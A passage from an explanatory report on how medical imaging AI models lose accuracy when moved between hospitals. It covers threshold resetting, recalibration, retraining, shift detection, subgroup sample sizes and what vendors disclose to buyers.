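A difference in tumour mix alone usually produces a small gap. Suppose a model is right for 75% of triple-negative breast tumours and 90% of other breast tumours, whatever the patient's race, and that 20% of Black patients and 10% of White patients have triple-negative tumours. Its accuracy would be 87% for Black patients and 88.5% for White patients, a gap of 1.5 points. Tumour mix could therefore explain part of the breast cancer gap. At these accuracies, though, it could not produce a gap of 16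 points even if every Black patient and no White patient had a triple-negative tumour.

A hospital could separate these causes by comparing Black and White patients who have the same tumour subtype and whose slides were processed in the same laboratory. It would need about 450 Black patients with that subtype to estimate an accuracy of 80% to within 3.7 points, the size of the breast cancer gap.

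## Resetting a model with a hospital's own images

When an imported model performs badly, a hospital can try to repair it with local images before replacing it. Nazim-E-Alam (2026), in *Cross-dataset transportability of pediatric chest X-ray deep learning across three countries*, measured how much performance this can restore. The model detects pneumonia in children and combines three training runs of a DenseNet-121. Nazim-E-Alam trained it and fixed its decision threshold on X-rays from Guangzhou, China, then tested it on X-rays from Bangladesh and Vietnam.

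| | Guangzhou, held-out test | Bangladesh | Vietnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | Part of 5,824 | 3,257 | 1,077 |
| AUROC | 0.976 | 0.798 | 0.742 |
| Sensitivity at the Guangzhou threshold | 95.1% | 6.2% | 0% |

The model still ranked images much better than chance in both countries, yet it missed 94% of pneumonias in Bangladesh and all of them in Vietnam. *Pediatric CXR Model Ranks Abroad, Frozen Threshold Barely Fires*, a summary by the medical software company PYCAD, gives the threshold as 0.9999728, the strictest that still caught at least 90% of pneumonias in a Guangzhou tuning set. A child with a score of 0.999 would therefore count as healthy, and slightly lower scores on foreign images could put nearly every case below the threshold. A looser threshold, also chosen from Guangzhou images alone, caught 69.0% of cases in Bangladesh but only 15.9% in Vietnam.

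In Bangladesh, the model's predicted probabilities also differed from the observed frequency of pneumonia by an average of 0.258. Some of its remaining ranking ability may not come from the lungs, because its AUROC in Bangladesh was still 0.719 when it was given only the background of the X-ray.

Nazim-E-Alam then recalibrated the scores using 163 labelled X-rays from Bangladesh and tested the result on 2,606 others. Sensitivity was 88.3%, but specificity was only 47.9%, and the model flagged 78.5% of all children, which means about 73% of them had pneumonia (0.73 × 88.3% + 0.27 × 52.1% = 78.5%). At a clinic where 5% of children have pneumonia, the same model would flag 54 of every 100, of whom only about 4 would have it. Over 200 repetitions with different sets of 163 images, sensitivity recovered but specificity varied widely, probably in part because each set contained only about 44 children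 without pneumonia.

### Three repairs in order of cost

The cheapest repair is a new threshold, which a hospital can set in five steps:

1. Collect local images with reliable diagnoses, from the kind of patients the model will serve.
2. Run the model on them and record the scores.
3. Choose a target sensitivity and read off the threshold. To catch 90% of 50 cases, use the 45th-highest score among them.
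4. Count the healthy images that score at or above the threshold, and decide whether staff can handle that many false alarms.
5. Check the result on different patients, because a threshold usually looks best on the images used to choose it.

In 2023, Kelly and colleagues ran Google's mammography system at 12 London sites without letting it affect care, and had to reset its threshold, which they had set on images from 2016. At the two screening services involved, the system would have recalled 11.3% and 12.3% of women, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. After about two weeks the researchers raised the threshold, and the system's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. Its AUROC for each breast was 0.98, the same as in the earlier test on stored images, so its scores had shifted without changing how well it ranked breasts with cancer above those without.

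The researchers relied mainly on recall rates, which are available long before cancer diagnoses. Matching the old recall rate works only if the disease is about as common as before. In the earlier screening clinic example, a model that called 170 of 1,000 source images positive should call 114 of 1,000 positive at the clinic, where fewer women are ill. If the clinic lowered the threshold until 170 images were positive again, at least 52 of the 56 extra positives would be false alarms.

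The second repair, recalibration, turns the scores into probabilities that match local experience. Platt scaling, the method used in Bangladesh, fits two numbers, a and b, to local labels:

log-odds of disease = a × (log-odds of the model's score) + b

Recalibration multiplies the log-odds of the model's score p, ln(p/(1 − p)), by a and then adds b. With invented values of a = 0.5 and b = −2, a score of 0.99 becomes a risk of 57% and a score of 0.9 becomes 29%. As long as a is positive, the images stay in the same order, so AUROC doesn't change. For yes-or-no decisions, recalibration is therefore equivalent to moving the threshold. In this example, a threshold of 50% risk is the same as a threshold of 0.982 on the original score. Recalibration also lets doctors read the score as a risk.

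If only the prevalence has changed, the hospital can multiply the model's predicted odds by the ratio of the new prevalence odds to the old, without fitting anything. For the screening clinic, where prevalence fell from 10% to 2%, the ratio is (0.02/0.98)/(0.10/0.90) = 0.18, which turns a score of 0.5 into the 15% risk worked out earlier. Godau and colleagues recommend first estimating the local prevalence, then recalibrating, choosing the decision rule, and testing the model with measures that use the local prevalence, in that order.

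Neither repair can restore a model's lost ability to rank cases correctly. *Cross-Sensor and Cross-Population Generalization of Deep Learning Models for Digital Mammography* compared models across four countries and found that AUROC fell by 0.2 to 0.3 when the models were moved. Its advice to recalibrate on local images is sound, but recalibration would not recover that loss.

Retraining is the most expensive repair, and it can change how the model ranks patients. The hospital divides its patients into training, tuning and test groups and continues the model's training on the first group. If it has few images, it usually adjusts only the last layers. It uses the tuning group to decide when to stop training and to set a new threshold, and the test group to compare the old and new models, both overall and for each demographic group. The vendor must give the hospital access to the network itself,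 not just its scores.

A small amount of retraining may achieve little. In Bangladesh, retraining the last part of the network on 326 images did not give a better AUROC than recalibration. Terespolsky, Yassi and colleagues argue in *The Case for Local AI Development* (2026) that retraining can also fail when the original data lack a locally common disease. Many of the former gold miners they work with in Southern Africa have silicosis, a dust-caused scarring of the lungs that can look like tuberculosis. The best commercial system had an AUROC above 0.98 for telling diseased lungs from normal ones, but 0.81 for picking out tuberculosis among miners with tuberculosis, silicosis or both.

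Researchers tested a public tuberculosis model on about 2,000 miners' X-rays and found that it grouped the local images together, whether or not the miner had the disease. They did not retrain the model, so their argument against retraining relies on other studies and on the shortage of local images. They recommend building models locally instead, though this can take far more data. *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026) describes a system built in Thailand with 874,858 X-rays whose labels radiologists had checked.

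| What changed | New threshold | Recalibration | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores moved up or down together, for example with a new scanner | Corrects it | Corrects it | Rarely needed |
| The disease became more or less common | Needed only if the hospital wants a different balance of missed cases and false alarms | Corrects it | Rarely needed |
| Images hide or distort the signs of disease | Cannot restore ranking | Cannot restore ranking | May help |
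| Patients have diseases the model has not seen | Cannot restore ranking | Cannot restore ranking | May help, with enough examples |
| Labels follow different rules | Fits the local labels, including their errors | Fits the local labels, including their errors | Learns the local labels, including their errors |

A threshold set on one collection of X-rays can also produce too many false alarms on another. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) set thresholds to catch 95% of tuberculosis cases in one collection and applied them to others. On X-rays from Montgomery County in the United States, one general-purpose model, OpenCLIP, caught 93.1% of cases, but its specificity was 7.5%, so it also flagged nearly everyone without the disease. A medical model, CheXficient, caught 96.6% of cases on the same X-rays with a specificity of 86.3%.

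### How the repairs affect patient groups

A shared threshold or a single recalibration treats every patient's score the same way, so it cannot correct a difference between groups, though it can change the size of the gap. For groups A and B in the earlier example, lowering the shared threshold from 1.16 to 0.76 would narrow the gap in sensitivity from 13 points to 9 but widen the gap in false positive rate from 6 points to 10. Calibration can also differ by group. In Kelly and colleagues' stored images, the Google system gave somewhat high scores to Asian women and to women aged 50 to 59, but mostly outside the range of thresholds used in the study.

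Retraining can raise overall performance without consistently narrowing the gaps between demographic groups. Gupta and colleagues compared three ways of adapting RAD-DINO, the pretrained chest X-ray network, to Boston images. The most complex method raised the average AUROC across eight findings from 0.816 to 0.864. The gap between racial groups shrank for lung lesions but grew for pneumonia, and only the gaps between X-ray views shrank fairly consistently. This test may overstate the method's benefit, because RAD-DINO was pretrained on many of the Boston images.

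Sometimes a group does worse while the average improves. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026) found this in intensive-care records, not images. At one target hospital, adding training data from any other hospital raised overall accuracy. Accuracy rose for White and Black patients, but almost every added hospital lowered it for patients recorded as "Other". More data from the target hospital itself generally raised accuracy overall and for each group, though usually by less than data from the best outside hospital.

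The veterans' hospital in Boston could have the same problem if it retrained a model on its own images, since 93% of its patients are men. Networks trained on one sex do worse on the other, so retraining might undo some of what the model had learned from women at the source hospital. The overall result might still improve, which can hide the loss because there are so few women. Keeping some source images of women in the training set could reduce the risk. Adding images of an under-represented group can also help that group most, as fine-tuning on the diverse skin photographs did for darker skin.

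### Finding out what kind of shift has occurred

Choosing the wrong repair can make a model worse. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, warn that a correction for prevalence can badly damage calibration if the real cause is a change in the images. They developed a way to tell the two apart without local diagnoses. It compares a batch of local images with up to 2,000 reference images on which the developer has validated the model:

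1. Compare the model's scores on the two sets. Separately, compare the images' features, using a general-purpose encoder that developers trained without labels.
2. If either comparison shows a significant difference, estimate the local prevalence from the scores.
3. Resample the reference images to match that prevalence, and repeat both comparisons.
4. If the features no longer differ, the cause is a prevalence shift.
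5. If the features still differ, the images have changed. If the scores differed before the resampling but no longer do, the prevalence has changed too.

The method compares both scores and features because each comparison misses some shifts. In chest X-rays, comparing scores detected fewer than 5% of changes in the ratio of men to women. In mammograms, with 250 examinations, comparing scores detected 25% of scanner changes, and comparing features detected at least 80% with every trained encoder. The full method correctly identified prevalence shifts 85% of the time with 500 images and 95% with 1,000. With 1,000 images, it also recognised 85% of cases in which both prevalence and images had changed.

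Roschewitz and colleagues created the shifts by resampling existing collections, so real shifts between hospitals may be harder to classify. The method cannot distinguish a population shift from an acquisition shift, which matters to a hospital deciding whether to adjust its scanners or collect images of particular patients. It also doesn't test whether hospitals label images by different rules, because it uses no local labels.

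In *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*, Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues (2025) used labels to divide a performance gap between its causes. Their networks outlined multiple sclerosis damage in brain scans. The effect of one change can depend on whether another has already happened, so they averaged each change's effect over every possible order.

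Suppose a network scores 0.80 at the source, 0.74 if only the scanner changes, 0.72 if only the labelling changes and 0.70 if both do. Changing the scanner lowers the score by 0.06 if it happens first and 0.02 if it happens second, an average of 0.04. Changing the labelling lowers it by 0.08 if it happens first and 0.04 if it happens second, an average of 0.06. The two averages add up to the whole gap of 0.10. Hospitals seldom change one thing at a time, so the researchers estimated the scores for each change alone by reweighting the source data.

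When a different person drew the outlines, labelling accounted for an average loss of 7.4% and image differences for 1.6%. When the hospital changed, image differences accounted for 6.5% and labelling for 2.6%. The standard deviations were larger than most of these averages, and the data came from only 53 patients, so a single hospital could see very different results.

Detecting a shift does not show that the model has become less accurate. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, altered chest X-rays in 30 ways, such as blurring or darkening them, and monitored two DenseNet-121 networks. An alarm based on the networks' internal features went off in 97% of cases, and one based on their outputs went off in 52%. When the researchers changed the features in a way that left every output the same, the feature alarm still went off all six times.

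The change in the average predicted probability was the best sign that the probabilities had become less accurate, but other signals were better signs that AUROC had fallen. Both networks also fell short of the minimum AUROC that the researchers had set in advance. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) likewise concluded that a shift alarm detects a change but does not reliably predict harm. A hospital still needs some labelled images to know whether the model needs repair.

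### How many images a hospital needs

Most hospitals have enough images to check a model's overall sensitivity, but not its sensitivity in a small group. The number of images with the disease needed to estimate a sensitivity S to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, is approximately:

n = 1.96² × S × (1 − S) / d²

For a sensitivity of 0.80 and a margin of 0.05, n is 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025, or 246 images that show the disease. If 5% of the group's images show the disease, the hospital needs about 4,900 images from that group. If the group makes up 6.7% of patients, as women do among the Boston veterans, it needs about 73,000 images in total.

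| Group's share of patients | Total images, 5% prevalence, margin of 5 points | Total images, 5% prevalence, margin of 10 points | Total images, 1% prevalence, margin of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9,800 | 2,500 | 49,000 |
| 10% | 49,000 | 12,400 | 246,000 |
| 6.7% | 73,000 | 18,500 | 367,000 |

These totals assume one image per patient. Trillium Health Partners, the Ontario system that tested a triage model, takes about 41,000 chest X-rays a year, so collecting 73,000 would take nearly two years even if no patient returned. The Boston veterans' collection spans 13 years but includes only 2,390 women. If 5% of them had the disease, there would be about 120 cases, enough for a margin of error of about 7 percentage points.

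Measuring a gap in sensitivity between two groups takes more data than measuring sensitivity in one group. With 246 diseased images from each group, the margin of error on the difference is about 7 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 0.80 in one group and 0.70 in the other, a hospital needs about 290 diseased images per group.

Even a large study can include too few positive cases to measure sensitivity precisely. Of the 45,602 women in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, only 35 had cancer and were screened on Siemens machines. Sensitivity in that group was 5.7 points lower with AI than with two human readers, a difference of two cancers. The official tuning set of the Guangzhou X-rays has eight images with pneumonia and eight without, according to *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026). With eight cases,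 measured sensitivity can only move in steps of 12.5 points, so a developer could not tune the model to exactly 90%.

A hospital can reduce the labelling work by searching its records for patients with the disease instead of labelling every image. *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis* used a version of this approach, estimating sensitivity from 563 cases chosen to include more disease than usual, each read by six experts. The study then used 15,786 X-rays from a year of routine work to calculate how many alerts each threshold would produce, and chose thresholds for different patient subgroups. The routine X-rays make the alert rates precise, but the sensitivity estimate for a small subgroup still depends on its share of the 563 cases. Searching old reports also misses patients whose disease the radiologist overlooked.

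Several hospitals that use the same product could combine their results. Each would first have to calculate the gap between groups among its own patients, because pooling the images would mix differences between groups with differences between hospitals.

### What a buyer is told

A hospital that cannot test a model on small groups itself depends on what the seller reports, which is usually little. The reviews covered earlier found that few cleared devices come with demographic details and that hardly any published validation studies give results by race or ethnicity. If the seller gives only an overall sensitivity and the mix of patients, a buyer can work out only the lowest sensitivity that a group could have.

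Professional guidance increasingly calls for hospitals to do their own checks. The American College of Radiology advises them to run acceptance tests, and *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* recommends local validation, a new threshold where necessary, and continuous monitoring. The paper recommends local recalibration only where the product and the law allow it, so a hospital should check both before buying. The college's Assess-AI programme helps radiology departments track how their products perform.

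Buyers also have no good way to learn from problems at other hospitals. The US Food and Drug Administration collects reports of harm from medical devices in MAUDE, a public database. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* points out that a change in the kind of patients a device is used on does not count as an adverse event, so hospitals cannot report it there. The paper proposes changing the database to encourage such reports and to record where developers first built each product and on which patients.
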